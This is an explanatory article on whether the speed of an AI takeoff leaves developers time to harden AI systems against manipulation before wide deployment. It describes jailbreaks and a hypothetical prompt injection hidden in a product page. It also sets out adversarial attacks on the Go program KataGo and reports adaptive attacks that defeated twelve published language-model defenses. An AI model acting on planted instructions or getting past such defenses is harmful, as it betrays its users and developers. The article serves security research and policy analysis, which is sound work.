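# Whether AI takeoff speed affects how secure AI systems can be made before they are widely deployed

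## What takeoff speed and security mean in this question

AI takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as humans to AI far more capable than humans. Takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens in calendar time. People who expect a fast takeoff usually point to a feedback loop that Irving John Good described in the 1960s, which most writers now call recursive self-improvement. In this loop, AI systems that can do AI research speed up the development of their successors, which speed it up further.

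AI security concerns how people, and other AI systems, can manipulate an AI system by choosing inputs that make it act against the wishes of its developer or user. Fixing these vulnerabilities has been slow so far. Researchers first described the problem in image classifiers (programs that label pictures) in 2013. Nearly a decade later, the best classifiers were still vulnerable despite intense work on defences, as the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI noted in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). If AI goes from human level to far beyond it faster than such vulnerabilities can be fixed, people may end up relying on very powerful systems that strangers can still manipulate.

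How serious that worry is depends a good deal on what "fast" means and on what counts as secure.

### Takeoff by the clock and by the economy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His clock starts when machines reach human-level general intelligence and stops when a machine becomes radically superintelligent. Minutes to days is a fast takeoff, months or years a moderate one, decades or centuries a slow one. (Three weeks, oddly, falls into none of these classes.)

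Behind the classes stands a simple model, which *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, sets out as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. At first, people supply the effort. After a point that Bostrom calls crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, and Good's loop begins. The takeoff is short if effort rises while recalcitrance stays constant or falls. It is long if each improvement is so much harder than the last that the extra effort only maintains the pace of improvement.

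Takeoff speed is hard to measure because it is unclear when a takeoff starts. The research group AI Impacts, in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), called the criteria for a takeoff having occurred "generally ambiguous", and the unevenness of AI abilities makes this worse. KataGo, for example, plays the board game Go at a superhuman level but struggles with positions that call for careful counting. If abilities are that uneven within one game, reaching "human level" across all abilities is more of a gradual process than an event with a date, and two forecasters could agree about every future event and still report takeoffs of different lengths. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, avoided this problem by fixing the end points. He measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted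 by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition based on economic output, which requires no judgement about intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a four-year doubling is fast by ordinary standards, since it requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas an economy growing by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double.

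To check how unusual a fast takeoff would be, AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times that number. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, one of which coincides with the beginnings of agriculture. Records that far back are sparse, so the finding is rough. Still, a takeoff that failed Christiano's test for slowness would break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years.

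The two definitions diverge if capabilities leap inside laboratories before deployment, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of this RAND review, and human researchers directed and checked it. If fairly ordinary AI doubled world output over four years, and one laboratory then took a system from human level to superintelligence in a week, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Bostrom's.

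AI can also develop gradually and yet have no major effect on the economy until very late, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues. In a made-up economy, suppose output from everything other than AI stays at 100 units, while AI output starts at 1 unit and quadruples every year. Total output in successive years is 101, 104, 116, 164 and 356. It more than doubles in the last of those years, and it had not doubled over any four years before that year began. By Christiano's definition this takeoff is not slow, even though AI grew at a steady rate throughout and may have taken years to get from human level to well beyond it. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also lists Christiano's proxy among the uses of output figures that it rejects or would hedge with warnings.

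Calendar time is the better measure of takeoff speed for a question about security, because testers and engineers work in weeks and months regardless of what the economy is doing. Unlike calendar time, Christiano's measure reflects whether the world was already using powerful AI, and running into its faults, before the final stage of takeoff.

People who define takeoff speed by elapsed time still use the labels differently, so "fast" means little without a number of months or years. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put "months, weeks, or days" under fast and "years or decades" under slow, with nothing in between. An 18-month takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition and on the border between fast and slow by theirs, and many people now would call it fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog review of Davidson's report,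 uses "fast" for a longer takeoff, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs to all of them in about three years and becomes significantly superhuman within a year after that.

### Timelines, continuity and diffusion

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, whereas takeoff speed is how quickly it improves after that. Human-level AI might arrive in 2028 and take twenty years to become much more capable, or arrive in 2060 and become much more capable in a month.

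OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI generally smarter than humans), calls a slower takeoff "easier to make safe". A footnote puts timelines and takeoff speed on separate axes of a two-by-two matrix and describes short timelines with a slow takeoff as the safest quadrant. According to the footnote, if AI arrives early, there will be less spare computing power for a new system to take up at once, so a slow takeoff is more likely. A person can therefore hold that timelines affect takeoff speed without treating them as the same quantity, and a forecast that AI will arrive soon is not by itself evidence that takeoff will be fast.

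Continuity is about whether progress comes in jumps. It is the property most often confused with speed, largely because "slow takeoff" came to mean a smooth one. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a LessWrong forum writer who goes by Raemon complained that this usage leads people to expect more calendar time than anyone is promising. Raemon thinks a smooth takeoff may well be the faster of the two, because AI contributes to AI development throughout, whereas in a jumpy takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI research until near the end. Raemon holds this view only weakly, but continuity and speed are distinct even if it is wrong. A smooth takeoff could be over in six months, and a jumpy one could have two abrupt jumps ten years apart. Astral Codex Ten makes the same distinction by comparison with the slope of Mount Everest, which is steep but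 has no jumps.

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI announced it no longer expected a sudden breakthrough and now saw the development of general AI as a continuous process. The announcement concerned continuity and did not specify how many months the process would take.

Diffusion is the rate at which people and organisations adopt AI that already exists. A slide deck on Davidson's framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguishes "capabilities takeoff speed", how quickly AI improves, from "impact takeoff speed", how quickly its effect on the world grows. Technologies have diffused at very different speeds. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, while electricity produced no measurable gain in productivity for decades after its introduction, as Sarma and colleagues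 recount.

A laboratory might take a system from human level to far beyond it in three months, then let nobody outside the company use it for two years. This would be a fast takeoff with slow diffusion. Sarma and colleagues add that some people find this case particularly worrying, since outsiders would see little of the change until the company decided to deploy. But the company could also use those two years to test the system's security. Wide deployment, meaning use by the public or by many organisations, is when the most people can try to manipulate a system and when their success could do the most harm. Because diffusion affects when that happens, the time available to secure a system doesn't depend on takeoff speed alone.

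### What it means to secure an AI system

A jailbreak is a user's input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a developer might train an online shop's AI assistant not to reveal staff discount codes. A customer who finds a wording that makes the assistant reveal a code has jailbroken it.

Now suppose the customer uses an AI agent, a program that reads web pages and buys things for her, to find a cheap kettle. One seller has hidden a line in a product page telling agents to choose this kettle at any price, and her agent obeys. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads and then follows as though its user had given it. The customer, who was the attacker in the jailbreak, is the victim here.

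Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. A system can be very reliable in ordinary use and still have little of it. The Go program KataGo, for example, routinely beats strong human players. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo itself, and the opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Thousands of ordinary games would not have revealed the weakness. Hardening, the work of finding and fixing such weaknesses, therefore requires a deliberate search for them.

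No useful system is perfectly robust, so the practical measure of security is how many attempts and how much skill, money and time an attack takes, and how often it then succeeds. According to FAR.AI's essay, even most major operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would let a stranger take control remotely. Most attackers can't find one, which is mostly what people mean when they call an operating system secure. FAR.AI thought machine learning was much less secure in 2023, and its best guess was that a "moderately resourced adversary" could exploit every machine learning system then doing a non-trivial task.

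A robustness score also means little unless the reader knows what the attacker was allowed to do. DensePure, a leading defence for image classifiers in 2022, could guarantee the right label on 77.8 per cent of pictures in a standard test if an attacker altered each picture by no more than a tiny fixed amount. When the attacker could change each picture three times as much, which is still too little for a person to see, the figure fell to 54.6 per cent.

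*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* sets a deliberately low standard for robustness. It counts the problem as solved if systems "cannot be practically exploited to cause catastrophic outcomes", and it uses this standard in asking whether the solution will come before AI transforms the world, afterwards or never. Systems could meet this standard and still be manipulated a good deal. Attackers could permanently trick AI systems into handing over 10 per cent more in every trade. They could even divert most of an AI system's resources for a while, as long as the damage was not permanent and they eventually ran out of tricks.

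The shop assistant meets this standard even if it regularly leaks discount codes, because the leaks can't cause a catastrophe. The same model, with the same weaknesses, might not meet it if it controlled a power grid. Whether a system is secure enough therefore depends on what it can do as well as how hard it is to fool, and a takeoff changes what AI systems can do. A developer could halve the success rate of attacks each year and still fall further short of the standard if the harm from a successful attack more than doubled each year. This is one reason to doubt that the number of months available for testing, by itself, measures how secure a system will be.

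Three related concerns are distinct from whether an AI system can be manipulated. The first is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Preventing theft means guarding computers and staff, but it also bears on manipulation, because an attacker who has the weights can examine the model's internals for weaknesses at leisure. The second is protecting everyone else against AI, for instance by repairing the software in hospitals and banks before attackers use AI to find its flaws. Such repairs would be needed even if nobody could manipulate any AI system, because attackers may own the systems they use. The third is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developer never wanted, with no outsider involved. Preventing this is a separate problem because a well-aligned system may still be easy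 to fool.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from human-level to far superhuman, and security is how hard the AI system itself is to manipulate. The question is whether a faster takeoff leaves developers less able to secure their systems before the public and many organisations use them, and whether a slower one gives them enough time.

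## How takeoff speed changes the time available for hardening

The hardening window is the time between when testers can first attack a system and when it is widely deployed. A fast takeoff seems certain to shorten this window, but it also makes very capable AI assistants available early, and they can do some of the hardening. Whether the window becomes too short depends on how much of the work they can take over.

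### Work that AI can speed up and work that it can't

Suppose that hardening a system to some chosen standard takes H months at today's pace. AI can do a share a of that work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as it does now. Then:

time needed = H × ((1 − a) + a/s)

(Computer scientists will recognise Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up of a program when only part of it can use extra processors.)

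The share a probably includes writing attacks, checking whether they worked and retraining the model on the results. The next section covers the evidence that AI can do this kind of research. The remaining work has to wait for people, real users or outside tests. For the shop assistant that leaks discount codes, an AI could try a million wordings overnight. But someone at the shop has to decide whether to accept a fix that also turns away honest customers, an outside testing firm has to find a free week, and some tricks will appear only after thousands of people have used the assistant. Cleverer AI doesn't shorten a trial that needs four weeks with real customers.

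All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose hardening takes 24 months without AI help (H), and AI can do 60 per cent of the work ten times faster. That part shrinks from 14.4 months to about 1.4, the other 9.6 months stay the same, and the total falls to about 11 months. Hardening would then fit within a takeoff of 36 or 18 months, but not one of 9.

Faster AI barely changes the result. The total would be 9.7 months if the assistants worked a hundred times faster instead of ten, and 9.6 months if they were infinitely fast, which is still too long for the nine-month takeoff. Handing over more of the work helps much more. If AI does 80 per cent of it ten times faster, the total falls to 6.7 months, which fits within all three takeoffs. With AI that works ten times faster, developers have to hand over at least 69 per cent of the work to finish within 9 months and at least 28 per cent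 to finish within 18. They can finish within 36 months without AI help.

In the example so far, developers harden the system only once. During a takeoff they would keep replacing it with a more capable one, whose new abilities bring new weaknesses. Suppose there are five model generations, and developers have to repeat a quarter of the original work after training each of the last four. Each repeat adds 6 months, so the work doubles from 24 months to 48. If assistants make 60 per cent of it ten times faster, it takes 22 months, which fits only the 36-month takeoff. Even if they did that 60 per cent instantly, the rest would take 19.2 months, slightly too long for an 18-month takeoff.

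| Assumptions (all invented) | Months needed | Takeoffs long enough |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 24 | 36 months |
| AI does 60% of the work 10 times faster | 11.0 | 18 and 36 months |
| AI does 60% infinitely fast | 9.6 | 18 and 36 months |
| AI does 80% 10 times faster | 6.7 | 9, 18 and 36 months |
| Five generations, AI does 60% 10 times faster | 22.1 | 36 months |
| Five generations, AI does 60% infinitely fast | 19.2 | 36 months |
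| Five generations, AI does 80% 10 times faster | 13.4 | 18 and 36 months |

How much takeoff speed matters depends on how much of the hardening work AI can't accelerate. If AI could speed up all of it in step with its own progress, hardening would keep pace with even a very fast takeoff. But if a large share has to wait for people, they have one month less to do it for every month that a faster takeoff removes.

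The example's most important simplification is that it treats the length of the takeoff as the time available for hardening. Developers can start hardening before the takeoff begins. If they had already finished the original 24 months of work by then, the four repeat rounds would take only 11 months, and an 18-month takeoff would be long enough. They can also delay releasing a finished system, which gives them more time without changing the takeoff. But they will probably want to release each generation when it is ready, without waiting for the last one. Five generations in 18 months means a new one every 3.6 months, which leaves enough time for a 2.8-month repeat round. In a nine-month takeoff, a new generation arrives every 1.8 months, before developers have finished hardening the previous one.

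The formula also leaves out attackers' use of AI. If AI helps attackers find new tricks fast enough to double developers' work, hardening takes 22 months instead of 11. If the work grows by a factor of more than about 2.2, hardening takes longer than the 24 months it would have taken with no AI on either side. Attackers may well gain more from AI than defenders do, since they don't need anyone's approval and don't have to check that an attack leaves honest customers unaffected.

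### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability appears in the leading models and when it becomes widely available. During this time, people know roughly what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

Her argument rests on two cost trends. Training the best model of the day costs more each year, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Training it in 2020 took computing worth at least an estimated $4.6 million, and two years later a company called Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. The paper also cites an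 estimate that 29 organisations had since trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did.

A government that wants to keep terrorists from using AI to attack the power grid has to restrict a fixed level of capability, and each year more people can afford that level. Toner compares this to an imaginary world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Eventually the authorities would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that trying to restrict such AI permanently would be invasive and ineffective. She is just as critical of supporters of open models who end their argument there, because the danger remains.

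Toner recommends using the delay to improve defenses. Operators of critical infrastructure could rework their security, and software makers could build the best models' cyber skills into widely used defensive products before attackers have those skills. Toner says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity and offers these ideas as sketches. Developers can also lengthen the buffer by keeping their leading models private for longer, and forecasters can lengthen it by identifying a dangerous capability earlier, so that preparation starts before any model has it.

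Restrictions on the leading models could let defenders use a newer model against attackers who have an older one. Toner agrees that this works to some extent in some cases, but she counts it as one of several ways to use the buffer. Restrictions wouldn't be enough on their own, because someone still has to build the defensive tools and get hospitals and power companies to install them, and AI can't speed up much of that work.

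In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI put open models, whose weights anyone can download, 4 months behind closed ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported a lag of 4 to 7 months for two open models on cyber tasks. Hardening takes 11 months in the invented example, which is longer than either measured buffer. To finish 24 months of work in 4 months, developers would need AI to do about 93 per cent of it ten times faster. To finish in 7 months, they would need AI to do about 79 per cent of it at that speed.

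Not all hardening has to finish within the buffer, though. Toner is concerned with protecting society from misuse, which Bernardi and colleagues also treat separately from making models harder to jailbreak. The end of the buffer affects jailbreaks and prompt injections quite differently:

- Resistance to jailbreaks keeps a dangerous capability away from misusers only while they can't get it elsewhere. Small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model whose weights they have, as Bernardi and colleagues note. Once an equally capable open model is out, a misuser has little reason to jailbreak the closed one, so this hardening has to be in place early or it does little good.
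- Resistance to prompt injection remains valuable for as long as people use agents. The customer whose agent buys kettles needs protection after the buffer ends, and perhaps more of it, because the seller who plants the hidden instruction can now use a stronger model to write it.

In a faster takeoff, AI changes more during each buffer. A lag of four months is 11 per cent of a 36-month takeoff, 22 per cent of an 18-month one and 44 per cent of a nine-month one. Figures for 2026 can't show whether the lag would hold steady, but even if it did, defenders in a fast takeoff would have to prepare for many new capabilities at once. Toner worries about this case, writing that if several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil, "I don't particularly like our chances." She adds that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation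 much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer for that skill.

### Economic models of pacing

Both the formula and the buffer treat time as something that developers either have or lack. In autumn 2026 Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published four connected papers that model how much safety a developer gains from extra months, and what the months cost. Their subject is pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than is technically possible. (Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports checking all of its output.)

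*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds its core model from compute, capability and safety knowledge. Compute consists of the laboratory's chips, data centres and electricity, and it doubles every six months. At full speed, the laboratory uses half of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

Capability runs from 0 to 1. It starts at the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's name for an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends at AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It grows according to this rule:

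pace of capability = research productivity of the current AI × √(compute spent on capability research)

Four times the compute therefore only doubles the pace. But with the same compute, the AI at the end of the takeoff does research ten times as fast as the AI at the start, so progress is slow at first and then very fast. In an 18-month takeoff, capability gets halfway only after about 15 months. The invented example above looks generous by comparison, because it assumed developers had tenfold help from the first day.

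Safety knowledge builds up month by month. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety. If the laboratory moved all its compute into safety research, 20 times the usual share, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast. Safety knowledge then reduces the danger:

danger per month = (danger of running the current AI + danger of each advance × pace) × e^(−safety knowledge)

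A slower takeoff gives safety research longer to work before each level of capability arrives. In the fitted model, a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. But a slower takeoff also means more months of running dangerous AI at each level, so it reduces the total danger only if the added knowledge removes more danger than the extra months of exposure add.

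The scenario's main numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. It estimates that a full-speed takeoff would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. It thinks a government limit on each company's risk, based on outside assessments, could cut that probability to about 40 per cent. Gan presents the results as consequences of those judgments, not as forecasts.

#### A minimum learning time

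The model has a close counterpart to the time-needed formula. Suppose a regulator caps the danger at 0.0492 a month, slightly less than a 5 per cent monthly chance of catastrophe. With no safety knowledge, the danger from just running the final AI would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research would have to halve it 5.8 times. If every chip worked on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the cap would take at least 17.2 months. With the usual 5 per cent of chips, it would take about 47 months.

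Reordering the research can't reduce that minimum. Gan allows 30 months: 18 for a full-speed takeoff, plus a year's delay before a rival would catch up. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can satisfy both the cap and the deadline. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a regulator would have to commit to both without knowing whether both could be met.

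Safety knowledge can also go out of date as AI improves, just as developers have to repeat hardening for each generation. If all of it keeps its value, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with the freed compute going to safety research, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. If half of it loses its value during the takeoff, even the best-timed 12-month pause leaves the probability at about 31 per cent. If stronger AI also makes safety research up to three times as productive, the best time to pause moves from the start to the ninth month, because later research is more productive and has less time to go out of date.

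#### Slowing down by choice

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan also asks why laboratories don't slow down by themselves. Three laboratories race for a commercial prize. Each gains from arriving early but bears only part of the risk its speed creates, so all of them go faster than they would under a common rule. The calculations for different races and rules also show what happens when the same technology develops at different speeds. In every row below, safety research gets 5 per cent of compute.

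| Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | 22.1 months | 66% |
| 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Extra time is very valuable here, but only because safety research works. Gan calculates that if safety research produced no knowledge, cutting capability research to 7.7 per cent of compute and stretching the takeoff to 30 months would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratories would spend longer running dangerous systems.

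Making AI safer doesn't always take more time. Gan (2026) considers shifting compute from customers to safety research, most heavily in the early months, without changing the amount used for capability research (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The takeoff still lasts 18 months, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff.

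#### From 18 months to 36

A takeoff might also last 36 months because the technology is harder to develop, without anyone deliberately slowing down. Gan reruns the main results for this case, but the comparison is easy to misread because the rerun doesn't hold everything else fixed. It keeps the 75 and 40 per cent probabilities, the growth of compute and the way laboratories divide compute at full speed, and refits the speed of research and the productivity of safety research to match. In the racing model, it also refits how much a head start helps a laboratory win the prize.

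Racing laboratories face a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe in both cases because that figure is an input, so the match doesn't show whether takeoff length affects risk. Laboratories in the longer takeoff build up safety knowledge for twice as many months, so the refit has to assume more dangerous AI to reach 75 per cent. It raises the danger of running the final system without any safety knowledge from 2.82 to 9.08 a month. Subtracting the 18-month result from the 36-month one therefore doesn't give the effect of 18 extra months. The comparison can only show whether a policy that helps in one case also helps in the other.

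Under a common rule for all laboratories, the probability of catastrophe is 6 per cent in the 18-month case and 4 per cent in the 36-month case, both far below 75 per cent. If the rule may delay the takeoff by no more than a year, the figures are 47 and 43 per cent. With the cap on monthly danger also refitted, meeting it takes at least 17.2 months of learning in the 18-month case and about 24 in the 36-month case, while the time allowed rises from 30 months to 48. The lowest productivity of safety research that could satisfy both the cap and the deadline falls only from 57 to 50 per cent of the fitted value, so an extra year and a half makes it only a little easier to meet both.

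One result does change direction. If safety research is half as productive as the scenario assumes, the cap raises the overall probability of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points in the 18-month takeoff but lowers it by 0.3 percentage points in the 36-month takeoff.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the model to two rival countries. The follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. The follower's compute keeps growing during a joint pause, so it could catch up faster by cheating. After 24 months it would need only about 5.7 months, which leaves the leader much less time to respond. In the paper's example, countries would willingly keep to the pause until about month 19, whichever takeoff length Gan assumes. The benefit of a pause depends more on takeoff length. A 36-month joint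 pause leaves a 2.3 per cent probability of catastrophe with an 18-month takeoff and 10.3 per cent with a 36-month takeoff, against 80 and 87 per cent if the countries race. These probabilities rise with takeoff length while those for the common rule fall, which is another reason not to read either pair as the effect of a slower takeoff.

In the racing model, a shorter takeoff can also lead laboratories to put more of their compute into capability research. If a head start is worth the same at every takeoff length, they put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows, when a full-speed takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, and 33 per cent when it lasts 36. The refit spreads the same total danger over fewer months, so each month of running dangerous AI is more dangerous and a laboratory gains more by hurrying through. The nine-month takeoff then takes only 7 months. Competition could therefore shorten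 the hardening window most where it was already shortest, although this result depends on the assumption that a fast takeoff carries as much total danger as a slow one.

All of these figures concern catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control and attributes to misalignment. The model doesn't include people trying to fool an AI system, and several of its assumptions fit manipulation badly. Safety knowledge keeps its full value in the baseline, whereas defenses against manipulation can lose value as attackers change their methods to get around them. The modeled risk also doesn't depend on how many people use the AI, so the model doesn't represent wide deployment. Finally, the risk ends when the takeoff does, on the assumption that a top-level AI still under human control can help align its successors, but people who manipulate AI systems for money would have no reason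 to stop then.

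## How quickly AI systems are becoming harder to manipulate

The time-needed formula starts from H, the months of work that hardening takes without AI help. H is hard to measure directly, so researchers have instead measured how well particular systems held up after months or years of work on their defenses, and how much time or money an attacker then needed. Their results show real progress since 2024, mostly in a few areas where companies deliberately worked on it. They give little reason to think that AI systems become harder to manipulate just by becoming more capable.

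### Image classifiers and Go programs

Since 2013, researchers have repeatedly published defenses for image classifiers and reported that attacks hardly ever succeed, and other teams have then broken those defenses with small variations on known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and identifies one approach that did better. In this approach, developers keep searching for new attacks on the current version of a model while they train it, and train it on whatever they find. This makes the model meaningfully harder to fool, but only with the kinds of attack they searched for. Training on a fixed collection of old attacks works much less well, because the model learns to resist those attacks but fails on new ones.

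Something similar happened with Go programs in under two years. The adversary that beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games was the second that Wang, Gleave and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their first used only 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training budget, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against a KataGo that played without looking ahead. The researchers blocked its trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary against the patched program. The new adversary exploited the fact that KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring, a weakness unrelated to the first. It won all 1,048 test games against the patched program without look-ahead. It also won 72 per cent of games against the unpatched program when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, far more than it needs to beat any human. Yet the adversary plays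 Go poorly enough that amateurs can beat it.

KataGo's developer began training the program against this weakness in December 2022, but attackers kept finding ways to beat it. A retrained adversary won 47 per cent of games against the May 2023 version. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the December 2023 version, which had gone through more than twice as much of this training. One new adversary won 65 per cent of games at the same depth of search. Another found a different weakness and won 91 per cent against a KataGo that searched less deeply. Training that adversary took 6 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The developer added positions from both adversaries to the training material in February 2024. Another adversary then won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version with a variation on the ring weakness, although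 KataGo now examined 65,536 positions before each move.

Those 17 months of work helped, but KataGo still lost more than half its games to an opponent that had trained to exploit it. In 2022 it had lost 72 per cent of its games while examining about 150 times as many positions as it did after that work.

Tseng and colleagues also tried two more ambitious defenses of their own. For the first, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final version lost only a few per cent of its games against the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, beat it in 81 per cent of games. For the second, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the ring weakness came from KataGo's design. Adversaries beat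 that program with the same kind of attack.

This is good evidence that superhuman ability doesn't bring robustness. Go should be easy to defend, since an attacker can only make legal moves and people can easily teach a novice to avoid the ring trap. It is less clear how far the result applies to commercial AI systems. KataGo's developer devoted well under 1 per cent of training games to the problem, and the researchers could query the program as often as they liked. A company can put more effort into defence, and can monitor and ban users.

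### When both sides get more computing power

During a takeoff, attackers and defenders would both have rapidly growing resources. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied which side gains more from this growth. They used Pythia language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

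Six of the seven tasks involved classification, because classifications are easy to check. The models had to detect spam, tell positive film reviews from negative ones, pick the more helpful of two conversations, pick the more harmless of two, check whether two passwords matched, and pick the longer of two words. In the seventh task, Qwen2.5 models had to refuse harmful requests, and another AI model judged whether they had. An attack counted as a success only if the model responded correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

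Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably make it harder to attack. On film reviews, an automated attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, though, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size seemed to make no difference. By contrast, attackers' success rate rose smoothly as they used more computing power, whatever the model or task.

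Training the models against attacks made them much more resistant. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90 per cent to under 20 per cent, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent. Larger models needed fewer rounds but used more computing power in total, because each round required more.

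Howe and colleagues then compared the two budgets. They worked out how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2 per cent of the time against a model whose developer has spent a given amount on this training. They plotted the results on a graph where equal distances along either axis stand for equal multiples, and drew a line through the points for each model. A straight line on such a graph means that:

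attack compute needed = c × (defense compute)^m

The slope of the line is m, and c depends on the model. If the slope is 1, attackers have to double their spending whenever the developer does to keep the same success rate. The slope was below 1 for every model in the study, so a smaller increase was enough.

If the slope were 0.5, a value invented for illustration, attackers would need about 41 per cent more (2^0.5 times as much) each time the developer doubled its spending. If the developer spent 1,024 times as much, attackers would need only 32 times as much. If the attackers' budget had also grown 1,024-fold, they would have 32 times what they needed and would succeed more than 2 per cent of the time.

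A slope below 1 means that defenders lose ground if both budgets grow at the same rate, not that attacking currently requires a smaller budget than defending. A developer does this training once per model, whereas the attacks in the study started from scratch on every input. The comparison therefore overstates the burden on some attackers, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, can reuse it without searching again.

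Howe and colleagues nevertheless think that defenders could come out ahead in the long run, because the lines for larger models lie higher on the graph, which means that attackers must spend more to break a larger model when defense spending is the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer moves to a larger model each time it doubles its defense spending, and that each move raises c by 60 per cent. Each time the developer doubles its spending, attackers must then multiply theirs by 1.41 × 1.6, or about 2.3. Attackers' spending therefore has to grow faster than the developer's, even though the slope for any single model is still 0.5.

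If that trend continued, the growth of AI systems during a takeoff would help defenders, as long as they repeated the training for each new model. But this is a long extrapolation from fairly small models, mostly doing classification, with one method of defense. Companies combine several methods, and Howe and colleagues think a more efficient way of finding training examples could improve the trend.

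New kinds of attack could weaken models' protection. When researchers changed their attack slightly, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. After a bigger change, no model reliably stayed protected. In a fast takeoff, attackers would have new AI systems to help them invent attacks, so they might make bigger changes more often.

### Attackers who adapt

A determined attacker studies the defense and changes tactics when something fails. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses for language models against this kind of attacker. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each one, they chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work and let it improve through trial and error. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break defenses by hand.

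| Defense | What it does | Success rate of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Draw the model's attention back to the user's request | Above 95% for both |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known prompt injections | Succeeded in every case tested |
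| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% for all three |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs an agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |
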